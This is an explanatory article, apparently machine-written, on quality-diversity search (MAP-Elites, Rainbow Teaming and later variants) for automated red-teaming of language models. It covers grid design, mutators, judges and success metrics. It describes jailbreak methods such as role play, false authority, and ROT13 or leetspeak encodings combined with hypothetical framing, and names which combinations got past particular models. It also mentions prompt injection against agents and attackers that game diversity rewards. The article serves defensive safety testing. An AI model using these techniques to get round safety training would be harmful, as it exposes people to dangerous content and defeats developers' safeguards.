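# Quality-diversity search for jailbreaks: mapping a language model's weaknesses and training on the result

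## What quality-diversity search is and why it is used to test language models

Quality-diversity search is a family of algorithms that look for many different solutions to a problem, each as good as possible for its kind. For example, an engineer could use it to map the fastest robot at every combination of height and weight, whereas ordinary optimisation would look only for the fastest robot overall. Researchers in evolutionary computation developed the method in the 2010s, and safety researchers have since applied it to language models. There the solutions are inputs that make a model misbehave, and the map shows which kinds of misbehaviour a tester managed to draw out, and with which kinds of trick.

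This sort of work is called red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find failures that its developers can then fix. The model under test is the target. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse, such as help with a fraud. Because each run involves thousands of attempts, another model, the judge, usually decides whether each response is harmful. Some judges answer yes or no, some give a probability that the response is unsafe, and some pick the worse of two responses.

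### How a search for success loses variety

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) automated the whole process. One language model wrote questions, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind chatbot answered them, and a classifier marked each answer as offensive or not. When the question writer produced half a million questions from a one-line instruction, 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. The team then trained the question writer by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, with the classifier's output as the score. In the most aggressive setting, more than 40% of the replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the model kept repeating one kind of question that worked.

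The team had expected this. Their training included a penalty that grows as the question writer drifts away from the model it started as. A heavier penalty makes the questions more varied, but fewer of them succeed. With a somewhat heavier penalty, the questions were about as varied as those written by paid human adversaries, and about as hard for the chatbot to handle.

*Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* by Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) attributes the loss of variety to a score that doesn't reward finding a second kind of attack. Once training finds a few inputs that work, it makes them more probable, and the attacker settles into repeating them. Hong and colleagues found that a heavier penalty sacrifices too many successes, and that extra randomness in the attacker's output barely widens the range of working attacks it finds. Adding a bonus for inputs unlike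 the attacker's earlier ones helped. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) reports that removing a diversity bonus from the score made the attacker collapse onto a very narrow set of inputs. One sample aimed at GPT-2-xl consisted of two common words repeated over and over.

These are old models, but better attackers seem to have the same problem. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trained an attacker and a target against each other and found that the variety of the attacks tended to collapse over training. Two recent techniques meant to prevent this did not fix it.

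Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the effect and put numbers on it. The attacker, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, wrote 16 attacks for each harmful request. The target, Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini, answered, and a classifier marked each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training then weighted each attack by how it did relative to its group:

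weight = (own result − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attacks succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. These weights are the same whether the four successes use four different ideas or one idea in four wordings. Training also included a small penalty for drifting from the original model, but no reward for variety.

Over 24 rounds of attacker training in each of three runs, the average distance between attacks on the same request (measured on numerical representations of the texts) fell to between 61% and 63% of its starting value. Meanwhile, the first attack's success rate on 26 test requests rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%, as judged by the HarmBench classifier against the original, unhardened target. Some of the distance was lost because attacks got longer, and longer texts tend to sit closer together on this measure.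 When Tava compared attacks of similar length, between 68% and 72% of the distance remained. Attacks that present the request as fiction or a thought experiment grew from 14% of successes early on to 63% late. By the final update, though, that share was 79% in one run and 32% in another, so how much the attacks concentrate on this tactic depends a good deal on luck.

In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava found that the attacker lost diversity sooner when the target was frozen so that it learned nothing. The experiment tested whether the target's learning causes the loss, since fewer attacks work as the target learns to refuse, and this could limit the attacker to those that remain. After 12 iterations, the attacker kept 50% of its original spread against the frozen target, compared with 89% when the target was also learning. By iteration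 24, both attackers had lost close to half. Against the frozen target, 80% to 92% of the attacks in each of the last four iterations began with the same four words.

Over the last six iterations of the frozen run, attacks with the dominant opening succeeded 60% of the time and all the others 47% of the time. Although the gap was only 13 points, the search had almost stopped producing the other attacks. Tava ran each condition only once and does not claim to have isolated a single cause. Still, the result fits the account in Hong and colleagues. A long list of successful attacks from such a search may document one weakness thoroughly and leave out others.

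Some training methods aim for variety from the start. Generative flow networks, for example, learn to sample inputs in proportion to their score, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning seeks the highest score. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) report in *Active Attacks* that these networks do better but often still settle on a few easily exploited categories. The three sample attacks they print from one attacker trained this way all reword the same privacy request. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) add in *Stable-GFlowNet* that the unstable scores typical of red-teaming speed up this loss of variety.

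All of these methods try to repair the score. Quality-diversity search leaves the score alone and changes who competes with whom.

### From novelty search to MAP-Elites

Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, copy the better ones with random changes and drop the worse ones. This works as long as small improvements lead towards the goal. On some problems, called deceptive, they lead away from it, because the path to the best solution runs through solutions that look worse.

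Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley set out in 2011, responds to deception by ignoring the goal while searching. The user defines how to measure the distance between two behaviours, and the algorithm tries to produce as many different behaviours as it can, stopping when one happens to solve the task. In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) report that this can beat goal-driven search on deceptive problems but works poorly when the space of possible behaviours is very large. The space of possible texts is extremely large, so a red-teamer who rewarded novelty alone would presumably collect many strange inputs that do nothing.

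Lehman and Stanley also developed a version with local competition, in which performance counts again but a candidate competes only with others that behave like it. Mouret and Clune say this version was one of two algorithms that inspired their own, MAP-Elites (for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites"). MAP-Elites sorts candidates into a fixed grid by behavior, and each competes only with others in its cell. Mouret and Clune called it an "illumination algorithm" because it shows how performance varies across the whole search space. According to *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume*, another group introduced the term "quality diversity" in 2016. That paper also compares the method to ecology, where individuals compete within their niche but not directly with species in other niches.

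A quality-diversity search needs four things:

- a solution space, which holds everything the search could produce (for a language model, all possible input texts);
- a fitness function *f*, which gives each solution *x* a number *f*(*x*) for how well it works, often the probability that a classifier calls the target's response unsafe;
- a descriptor function *d*, which gives each solution its labels *d*(*x*), for instance the risk category "fraud" and the attack style "role play";
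- an archive, which is a grid with one cell for each combination of labels. The best solution found so far for a cell is that cell's elite.

An ordinary optimiser looks for the *x* with the highest *f*(*x*). *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) formulates quality-diversity search as looking, for every combination of labels *z*, for the *x* with the highest *f*(*x*) among those with *d*(*x*) = *z*. A grid of nine cells, one for each combination, therefore gives nine optimisation problems, which the search works on together.

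The basic MAP-Elites loop is short:

1. Generate a batch of random solutions. Compute the fitness and the descriptor of each, and put it in the matching cell. Where several land in one cell, keep the fittest.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and copy its elite.
3. Change the copy at random, or combine it with parts of another elite.
4. Compute the fitness and the descriptor of the result.
5. Look up the cell that matches the new descriptor. If the cell is empty, or its elite has lower fitness, the new solution takes the place. Otherwise discard it.
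6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the computing budget runs out or the archive reaches some agreed state, such as a given share of filled cells.

When the solutions are texts, random edits would mostly produce gibberish, so a language model makes the change in step 3. This model is the mutator: it rewrites an existing attack into a new candidate. (Rainbow Teaming also picks the destination cell before the mutator writes anything, where the original algorithm waits to see where a solution lands.)

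In step 5, the new solution may well land in a different cell from its parent. For example, a slight change to a tall, heavy robot can produce the best medium-sized one so far. Mouret and Clune call this "goal switching" and think it is a large part of why the method works. As evidence, they cite a 2015 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which MAP-Elites found better solutions in each cell than separate searches run for each cell.

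Some cells may stay empty until the search ends. Mouret and Clune write that this may be because no solution with those labels exists, as physics may rule out a robot of a certain height and weight, or because the search failed to find one. An empty cell looks the same in both cases, so a red-teamer cannot conclude from it that the target is safe against that kind of attack.

### Three numbers for one archive

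A small example shows how to read a finished archive. Suppose a search covers three risk categories and three attack styles, and suppose that fitness is the judge's probability that the response is unsafe. The search ends with six filled cells:

| | Role play | Slang | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.9 | 0.8 | empty |
| Privacy | 0.9 | 0.2 | empty |
| Hate | 0.7 | empty | 0.1 |

Coverage is the share of cells that hold any attack, successful or not:

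coverage = filled cells ÷ all cells = 6 ÷ 9 = 67%

The QD-Score is the sum of the fitness values of all elites:

QD-Score = 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 3.6

The attack success rate is the share of tested attacks that the judge counts as successful. This needs a cut-off, say a fitness of 0.5. A cell whose attack passes the cut-off is a breached cell, and here there are four of them:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ tested attacks = 4 ÷ 6 = 67%

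This rate counts only filled cells, and it equals the coverage only by coincidence in this example. The search breached 4 of the grid's 9 cells, or 44%. A reader who sees "67%" without a denominator cannot tell which of three quite different things it measures.

The numbers can also move in opposite directions. If the search adds a weak attack with a fitness of 0.05 to an empty cell, coverage rises to 78% and the QD-Score to 3.65, but the attack success rate drops to 4 of 7, or 57%, even though the target is no safer. A second archive with four elites at 0.9 and five empty cells would have the same QD-Score as the original, 3.6, but a success rate of 100% and a coverage of 44%.

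Published success rates for archives usually divide by the number of filled cells. Samvelyan and colleagues report the proportion of prompts in the archive that elicit unsafe responses, according to each of two judges. GPT-4 assesses whether a response is unsafe in general. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, applies a stricter test and counts an attack only if the response violates the risk category of the attack's cell. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) also divides by the number of archive entries and sets its cut-off at a judge score of 0.7. On its scale, 0.7 means a response is harmful but off the topic of the request, so such responses count as successes, though it would also be reasonable to exclude them.

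### The case for using it on language models

In Rainbow Teaming, Samvelyan and colleagues at Meta, University College London and Oxford applied MAP-Elites to jailbreaks, and they give two reasons for the choice.

The first is that one successful attack can be a stepping stone to others. An input that gets a model to help with planning a crime may need only small changes to work for hacking too. This is goal switching again, with risk categories in place of robot sizes. Samvelyan and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2-chat 7B, a model from 2023. They compared the full method with one version that only rewrote attacks within their own cells and another that ignored the archive and wrote every attack from scratch. The full method had a higher success rate than either, which supports the stepping-stone idea for this one model. Testers would have to check again how far attacks carry over between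 categories in a newer model with different safety training.

Their second reason is that diagnosis and safety training both need a variety of attacks. A diagnosis that misses whole types of attack leaves the developer exposed to them, and safety training on a narrow set of attacks gives the model little practice against the rest. It therefore makes sense to search for variety directly rather than hope for it as a by-product. I think this is the stronger of the two reasons, because the evidence on trained attackers plainly shows what happens when variety isn't sought directly. Developers have also acted on it. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, says that Rainbow Teaming helped to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

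A search can also preserve different attacks without a grid. One way is the novelty bonus. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) uses another, grouping attacks into "species" by the compatibility of their texts, which requires no predefined labels. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, argue for labels because measures of word overlap or textual similarity may not capture meaningful differences in attack strategy. They prefer to define variety by what harm an attack elicits and how it does so, which is what a safety team wants to know.

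Tava's records give this argument some support. While the attackers were converging on one opening, a measure of overlap in three-word sequences stayed within 4% of its starting value, so a tester who relied on it would not have noticed the change. But the records also show that labels can mislead. In one run, the mix of attack families became more even during training, which looks like growing variety, but within each family the average distance between attacks on the same request fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

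## Choosing the risk categories and attack styles that define the grid

The tester chooses the risk categories and attack styles before the search starts, and this choice determines much of what the search can find. The search keeps only one attack per cell, even when two attacks in the same cell are very different. If the risk categories leave out privacy, the search doesn't target the extraction of personal data.

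### What published grids contain

Samvelyan and colleagues combined ten risk categories with ten attack styles into a grid of 100 cells. They based the risk categories on the Llama Guard classifier's taxonomy: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, discrimination, fraud, cybercrime and terrorism. The attack styles are slang, technical terms, role play, authority manipulation, misspellings, word play, emotional manipulation, hypotheticals, historical scenarios and uncommon dialects.

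The grid in Wang and colleagues has 14 risk categories and 11 styles, or 154 cells, which makes it larger than the Rainbow Teaming grid but coarser in places. Fraud, hacking, drugs and illegal weapons each have their own category in Rainbow Teaming. Wang and colleagues took their categories from Llama Guard 3, a later version of the classifier, which puts all four under "non-violent crimes". A role-play attack about fraud therefore competes with one about drugs for the same cell. The newer grid does have separate categories for defamation, privacy, intellectual property, elections and unsafe professional advice, which the older one lacks. Neither grid suits everyone, since a bank testing its customer-service assistant might want five kinds of fraud and no category for weapons.

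The eleventh style is a plain request that states the harmful aim openly. It is useful as a baseline for the other styles. If a plain request for help with fraud already works, the success of a slang version is little evidence that the slang mattered. The Rainbow Teaming grid has no cell for plain requests, so such a failure would appear under one of the ten disguises and look like a weakness to that disguise.

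The same two axes work for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or a file system. *T-MAP* (2026) combines eight attack styles with eight risk categories drawn from research on agent safety, giving 64 cells.

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) leaves out the risk category and classifies attacks only by how they are built. The first axis has six strategies: a direct jailbreak, role play, false authority, a hypothetical frame, a multi-turn frame and encoding. The second has six ways to write the text, including plain text, the ROT13 cipher (which shifts each letter by 13 places), leetspeak (which swaps letters for digits) and Pig Latin. The third sorts prompts by length into six bins. Every attack uses the same placeholder request for something harmful but unspecified. The archive can therefore show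 which kinds of attack avoid a refusal, but not for which harms, and an answer to such a vague request may contain nothing dangerous.

A simple program judged the responses by looking for typical refusal phrases. It gave 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous answer and 1 for compliance. (Some results also have a score of 0.8, which Mitra counts as a success without explaining how the judge arrives at it.) When Mitra checked 50 responses by hand, about 12% had the wrong score, mostly because the program had marked ambiguous answers as refusals. The results differed a good deal between targets:

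| Target | Best fitness | Strategies that reached 0.8 or more | Strategies that met only refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small-2 | 1.0 | all six | none |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.8 | hypothetical, multi-turn | direct, role play |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.8 | direct, multi-turn | authority |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.4 | none | none |

The attacks that succeeded on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini combined an encoding with a framing. A hypothetical frame in ROT13 or Pig Latin worked on GPT-4o-mini, while a direct request in ROT13 and a multi-turn frame in leetspeak worked on Gemini. Encoding without any other framing produced only ambiguous answers on most models. Mitra guesses that the encoding gets past keyword filters and the framing gets past filters for intent, but the experiment didn't examine any filters.

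The paper's abstract page at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, describes Claude's result as "robust refusal", but the full text describes answers that acknowledged the scenario and steered away from it without giving restricted content. These answers scored 0.4 in every cell, so the search had no higher-scoring cell to build on. Mitra does not claim that Claude would withstand a larger search.

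Mitra ran the experiments in January 2026, but the three commercial models first appeared in 2024 and Devstral is a small coding model without dedicated safety training, so the table doesn't show how current models would perform. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini had the same best fitness but were vulnerable to different attacks, which is why a tester might want an archive as well as a success rate.

### How axes multiply the cells

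Risk category and attack style are categorical axes, made up of named bins in no particular order. A numerical axis is a range that the tester cuts into intervals, such as prompt length. Either way, the size of the grid is a product:

number of cells = bins on the first axis × bins on the second × bins on the third, and so on

Adding ten languages as a third dimension of the Rainbow Teaming grid would increase it from 100 cells to 1,000. With the same computing budget, each cell would get a tenth of the attempts.

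Numerical axes make it easy to end up with many cells. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, use two of them: how indirectly an attack puts its request, and how much authority its author claims to have. A language model scores each attack from 0 to 1 on both, and the grid cuts each range into 25 intervals. Published searches differ widely in how many candidates they can afford for each cell:

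| Search | Axes | Cells | Candidates per cell, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues | 10 risk categories × 10 styles | 100 | about 320 |
| *T-MAP* | 8 risk categories × 8 styles | 64 | about 5 |
| Mitra | 6 strategies × 6 encodings × 6 lengths | 216 | about 4 |
| Munshi and colleagues | 25 levels of indirectness × 25 levels of authority | 625 | 24 |

The last column gives the size of each run divided by the number of cells. The Rainbow Teaming figure is based on an assumed 2,000 iterations with 16 candidates each, the usual setting in that work. An empty or weak cell is much less informative after four attempts than after 320.

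Extra axes can also create cells that no attack could fill. Mitra's search filled 36 of its 216 cells (16.7%) and stopped finding new ones around generation 20 of 30, which Mitra takes as a sign that the budget was large enough. But "encoding" is both a strategy and a separate axis in that grid, and one option on that axis is no encoding. Six cells, one for each length, therefore combine the encoding strategy with no encoding. Length also depends on the frame, since some frames need more words than others. Low coverage on such a grid may be due more to the grid than to the search or the target.

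A numerical axis can show where behaviour changes. On Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024, Munshi and colleagues found high harm scores almost everywhere except in narrow bands at certain levels of claimed authority. They found similar bands on GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5-Mini, and suggest that models recognise authority in steps. But the bands could also come from the scoring model, if it tends to give certain round numbers. Each cell is only 0.04 wide, and a language model probably can't tell an authority level of 0.50 from one of 0.54. The map also doesn't show the type of harm, because the fitness is the highest of ten harm scores. A tester who wants to know whether the weak spots concern fraud or self-harm would need a third axis.

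Samvelyan and colleagues tried three axes in a different setting, a search for trivia questions that a model gets wrong. The grid had ten topics, four question words (who, what, when and where) and ten length bins between 24 and 96 characters, which made 400 cells. The target was Llama 2-chat 7B, from 2023, and the 70-billion-parameter version answered the same questions. A judge checked whether each question was factual and objective and whether the larger model's answer was better. A question that met both conditions entered the archive with a fitness of 1. One that failed could still fill an empty cell, with a fitness of 0.1, so that later questions could build on it. One successful question asked for the name of the ship in *Moby-Dick*, which the target gave as the USS Enterprise.

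The comparison was with a baseline that wrote each question from scratch and reused nothing from the archive:

| | Coverage | Mean fitness | Word overlap between questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing earlier questions | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Writing from scratch | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Reusing existing questions filled about 388 cells, compared with about 360 for the baseline. The difference in fitness matters more. Every question scores either 1 or 0.1, so if the mean leaves out empty cells, a mean of 0.91 implies that about 90% of the filled cells held a question that passed the check, compared with 77% for the baseline. The baseline's gaps were mostly among the short questions, which is plausible because a model that writes from scratch will tend towards its usual length, while one that rewrites an existing question can shorten it. So reuse still helped on a grid four times the usual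 size, though trivia questions are presumably easier to spread over a grid than jailbreaks, which also have to get past safety training.

### Assigning labels or measuring them

A search must assign each new attack to a cell, either before or after writing it. Rainbow Teaming does so before, so an attack written for, say, fraud and misspellings competes for that cell even if the finished attack fits a different one.

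Samvelyan and colleagues give three reasons for this. It avoids the mistakes a classifier would make in sorting the attacks. It keeps the search from missing categories that the mutator rarely produces by itself. It also directs the search toward cells whose attacks are still weak, because cells with low fitness are drawn more often as the destination.

The drawback is that nobody checks whether the mutator followed its instructions. If it fails to add any misspellings, a plain request ends up in the misspellings column. The judge in Rainbow Teaming won't catch this, since it compares only the two responses, not the attacks. Llama Guard's stricter test at least provides a check on the risk category after the search, though not on the style. On Llama 2-chat 7B, 95% of the attacks passed this test, so the risk labels there seem to have been mostly right.

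Categories can also overlap. An attack about terrorism may fit both "criminal planning" and "violence and hate", and one very effective prompt could fill several cells almost unchanged. Samvelyan and colleagues saw this happen when they allowed candidates that closely resembled their parents, so they added a filter to reject them.

Wang and colleagues classify the finished attack instead. The target answers first. Llama Guard 3 then reads the attack and the response and picks the most probable risk category, and a general-purpose language model reads the attack alone and picks one of the eleven styles. An attack that was meant to be slang but came out as role play goes into the role-play column, where it may beat the current elite. No effort goes to waste because the mutator missed its aim, and the archive describes the attacks as they are. (The training method in that work also rewards attackers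 for hitting the cell they were asked for.)

Classifying every candidate takes extra model calls, and the classifiers make errors. An attack that combines role play with slang gets only one style label. When the target refuses, the response contains no harm to classify, so the risk label must be based on what the attack asked for.

To test how much the results depend on the style judge, Wang and colleagues had a second model relabel the styles of the same attacks and left the harm scores unchanged. The QD-Score of their method fell from 102.2 to 96.2 on Llama-3.1-8B, from 93.9 to 91.9 on Gemma-2-9B and from 130.2 to 117.4 on Qwen2.5-7B. Relabeling can lower the score by putting two elites in the same cell, where only the better one counts. Their method stayed ahead of the two other training methods they compared it with, so its lead doesn't depend on one judge. The judges may have disagreed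 on a larger share of the labels than the 2% to 10% drops in score, because the QD-Score stays the same when two elites swap cells.

The same work gives a rough idea of how much assigned and measured labels can differ. When Wang and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming and sorted its attacks with their own classifiers, the attacks covered 40% of the 154 cells on Llama-3.1-8B, 46% on Qwen2.5-7B and 66% on Gemma-2-9B. A search that assigns labels usually fills nearly all of its grid, because any candidate can take an empty cell. Mislabelled attacks would explain part of the gap, but the comparison also used a different grid, different starting attacks and a competing team's reimplementation.

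Mitra labels each attack with the strategy and encoding that a program used to assemble it, so the label always matches how the attack was built. The label can still mislead readers. The "multi-turn" strategy, for example, only imitates a conversation within a single message, and the target answers once. Successes in that column therefore don't measure how well GPT-4o-mini or Gemini would resist attacks over a real conversation.

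A tester could combine the two approaches by assigning each new prompt a target cell during the search and classifying the elites afterward. The share of elites whose assigned and classified labels match would show how far to trust the map, and a person could read a sample of the mismatches.

### Attacks that nobody listed

The main objection to all these grids is that they have no cell for kinds of attack their designers didn't think of. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method and suggest that future versions could discover the categories automatically.

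A search that assigns labels never prompts the mutator for an unlisted kind of attack. If the mutator produces one by accident, the search stores it under an existing label, where a stronger attack of a familiar kind may replace it. Numerical axes don't solve either problem, since somebody still has to decide that authority or indirectness is worth measuring.

One way to deal with the first problem is to let the list grow. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) adds new attack types over time and records how well each strategy has worked. Its comparison with earlier methods lists Rainbow Teaming as unable to add new attacks. Another way is to reward novelty directly. According to *AutoPI* (2026), the red-teaming of Google's Gemini 4 rewards new manipulation techniques, but Google has published neither its division into strategies nor any coverage figures, so outsiders can't tell how much it covered. *AutoPI*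 also cites a finding that attackers trained on a diversity reward tend to exploit the measure instead of becoming more diverse. *AutoPI* itself studies prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads while working, such as a web page, contains instructions meant to hijack it. It calls Rainbow Teaming's archive "hand-defined", but its own search also follows a taxonomy.

To address the second problem, researchers have tried to do without named categories. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025), which is not about language models, describes each behaviour with a list of 2,560 numbers that a neural network produces from images. An ordinary grid is impossible here, because even two intervals per number would give 2 to the power of 2,560 cells. The archive therefore starts small and grows towards the behaviours that occur. Its cells have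 no names, so a safety team using this method would have to read the attacks to find out what each cell contains.

Automatic grouping also depends heavily on how similarity is measured. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* sorted the same 3,139 attack prompts with two measures. The first compares numerical representations of the texts, and the second uses a model to judge whether each text logically implies the other. In both cases the algorithm linked similar prompts into chains, so two dissimilar prompts could share a group if other prompts connected them. Only 1.7% of the grouped prompts were off their group's topic with the first measure, compared with 80.6% with the second, most of them in one enormous group. The algorithm's settings differed slightly between the two, but the pattern held when the researchers made links about equally common under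 both measures.

In full searches with these measures, the number of groups did not reliably predict how good or varied the best prompts would be. The first measure typically produced 55 groups and the second only two, but the median fitness of the 50 best prompts was 0.80 in both cases. With the second measure, many of the strongest prompts were variants of a few starting requests, especially one about attacking databases. However, configurations with more groups did not consistently produce more varied top prompts. Anyone who replaces named categories with automatic ones would therefore have to check the groups by hand, which removes some of the advantage of automating them.

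*T-MAP* keeps its named grid but also counts the different sequences of tool calls among successful attacks, which no axis of the grid describes. It tested agents in five environments, such as Gmail and Slack, and a language model judged whether the agent had carried out the harmful task through its tools. With GPT-5-mini as the target, 57.8% of the final attacks succeeded on average, against 32.5% for a search in the style of Rainbow Teaming. The successful attacks used an average of 21.8 different sequences per environment, compared with 12.8 for the other search, and nobody had to list the sequences in advance. A tester could also count other properties that are easy to record, and might notice a pattern worth adding as an axis in the next search.

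## Running the search step by step

*T-MAP*, *AutoRedTeamer* and Wang and colleagues all compare against Rainbow Teaming, so its loop is worth examining in detail. Samvelyan and colleagues used an instruction-tuned Llama 2 70B as both mutator and judge. An attack's fitness is the probability Llama Guard assigns to the target's response being unsafe.

The archive needs some attacks before the loop can start. In the safety experiments, the mutator wrote requests from scratch for the risk categories and then rewrote them in the attack styles. A tester can also start from an existing collection, as in the trivia search, which began with 256 questions from a public quiz dataset.

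### One iteration

The paper illustrates the loop with a parent from the cell "criminal planning, role play" and a destination in the cell "fraud, misspellings". The steps are:

1. Pick a parent. The search draws one elite from the archive, and every elite has the same chance.
2. Pick a destination cell. Cells with low fitness have a better chance.
3. Mutate once per axis. The mutator rewrites the parent so that it asks about fraud, then rewrites the result with misspellings.
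4. Compare the candidate with its parent. If the two texts overlap too much, discard the candidate.
5. Send the candidate to the target and record the response.
6. Look up the destination cell. If it is empty, the candidate takes it without a contest. Otherwise the judge compares the new response with the one on file for the current elite and picks the more harmful.
7. If the new response wins, replace the elite, store the response and compute the new fitness. If it loses, keep the old elite.

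In step 6, the judge gets the target's response to the old elite from when that elite entered the archive, not a new one. That response may have been a lucky result for the attack. Samvelyan and colleagues note that models occasionally refuse even strong attacks on a second try. A tester who wants reliable attacks should therefore run each one in the finished archive against the target several more times.

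Unlike in the original MAP-Elites, a cell's fitness can also fall, because the judge picks the winner but Llama Guard's score sets the fitness, and the two may rank responses differently. Suppose the current elite has a fitness of 0.8, and the judge picks a new response that Llama Guard scores at 0.6. The cell's fitness drops to 0.6, and the search will then return to that cell more often.

### Choosing the destination

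To favour weak cells, the search gives each cell a weight that shrinks as its fitness *F* grows:

weight = exp(−*F* ÷ *t*)

The chance of drawing a cell is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The number *t*, called the temperature, controls how strongly the search prefers weak cells. For an archive with only three cells, the chances would be:

| Cell | Fitness | Chance at *t* = 0.5 | Chance at *t* = 0.1 |
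|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, role play | 0.9 | 12% | 0.03% |
| Cybercrime, slang | 0.5 | 27% | 1.8% |
| Terrorism, misspellings | 0.1 | 61% | 98% |

At *t* = 0.5, for instance, the weights are 0.165, 0.368 and 0.819. They add up to 1.352, so the third has a 0.819/1.352, or 61%, chance of being picked. A higher temperature brings the three chances closer together.

Samvelyan and colleagues set *t* to 0.1, so their search should spend nearly all its effort on the cells with the lowest fitness. (The same settings list includes another, separate temperature of 0.7, which controls how random the generated text is.) Such a low *t* can be a problem when no attack works in one cell. If 99 cells have a fitness of 0.95 and one is stuck at 0.1, that one cell gets 98% of the draws. This is useful if the cell only needs more attempts, but wasteful if the target is truly robust there. At *t* = 0.5, the same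 cell would get about 5%. A tester could raise *t* or limit the attempts per cell.

The published pseudocode mistakenly omits the minus sign from the formula. Both the preprint and the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, print the weight as exp(*F* ÷ *t*), next to a comment saying that the line favours cells with low fitness. Samvelyan's thesis repeats the formula and comment. With the printed formula, the values in the last column of the table would be in reverse order, and the strongest cell would get 98% of the draws.

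This is probably a misprint rather than an error in the experiments. If half of the 100 cells had reached a fitness of 0.95 and the other half were still at 0.1, the printed formula would give the weak half only 0.02% of the draws, or about 7 of the 32,000 candidates in a full run. A search like that seems unlikely to have breached more than 90 cells. Anyone who implements the method from the paper should add the minus sign. When judging somebody else's run, a reader can ask how many candidates each cell received, because the hardest cells should have received the most.

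### What the mutator changes and what it keeps

In the paper's example, the first rewrite changes the crime from a break-in to a fraud but keeps the role-play frame. The second adds misspellings. The finished candidate therefore uses two tricks, although the cell it competes for is labeled with only one of them.

This is how a stepping stone works in practice. The search reuses a frame that succeeded in one cell to build an attack for another. Another illustration in the paper starts with a plain question about hacking and branches into six attacks, in two risk categories and six styles, though some of the branches are hypothetical. But inheritance also makes the archive harder to interpret. If an attack in the misspellings column succeeds, it may be because of the role-play frame it inherited. To find out, a tester could remove the frame, keep the misspellings and query the target again.

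The paper doesn't explain why the risk category comes first. One likely reason is that a language model asked to change the topic of a misspelled text would tend to correct the spelling too.

The mutator works from examples of the rewriting it should do. Samvelyan and colleagues wrote one set of instructions for all ten risk categories, but handwrote separate examples for each attack style. A tester can therefore add a risk category fairly easily, while adding a style takes more work.

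To prevent misuse, the team did not publish these instructions. Other teams have to write their own, and the quality of their search will depend on them. If a reimplementation finds few successful attacks, the target may be robust, or the mutator may have had poor examples. A tester can check which explanation is right by running the same search on an older model with known weaknesses.

### Filtering out near-copies

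The filter in step 4 keeps one effective prompt from spreading across the archive. It compares each candidate with its parent using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Samvelyan and colleagues set the maximum score at 0.6, which removed about 24% of the candidates. The filter runs before the candidate is sent to the target, so a rejected candidate requires two rewrites but no response or judging.

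They also ran the search on Llama 2-chat 7B without the filter:

| | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (share of the archive, judged by GPT-4) | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Self-BLEU (overlap in word sequences among the attacks) | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| BERTScore (similarity of the attacks' numerical representations) | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

The last row shows how much an ordinary file-compression program shrinks the archive by exploiting repetition. The archive shrinks to about a third of its original size with the filter and about a sixth without it.

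Self-BLEU somewhat favors the filter, since the filter uses BLEU and so directly reduces that kind of overlap. The other two measures are more independent of the filter, and they also show much more repetition in the unfiltered archive.

The search without the filter has a success rate seven percentage points higher, but many of its 99 successes are variations on the same few attacks, so they reveal less about the target and would make poorer training data. Reports of an archive's success rate should therefore always include a measure of variety. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that near-copies can still expose a weakness that exists regardless of topic. A tester who suspects such a weakness can check for it directly by trying one attack with ten different topics.

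The filter compares a candidate only with its parent, so two children of the same parent can both pass even if they closely resemble each other. BLEU also counts only exact word matches. If the mutator misspells nearly every word of a request, the score will be low even though the request is the same. A long prompt with only the topic changed will score high and fail. The filter is therefore likely to reject candidates most often in styles that leave most words intact.

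### What the main runs found

The main runs date from 2024 and used models that are now old. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search three times for each target, with 2,000 iterations per run on a 100-cell grid. GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the attacks in the final archives succeeded on Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The 13B and 70B Llama 2 models were no safer in this test, with success rates of 90% or more. Each final archive held 100 attacks, one for every cell, so the success rate is also the share of cells breached.

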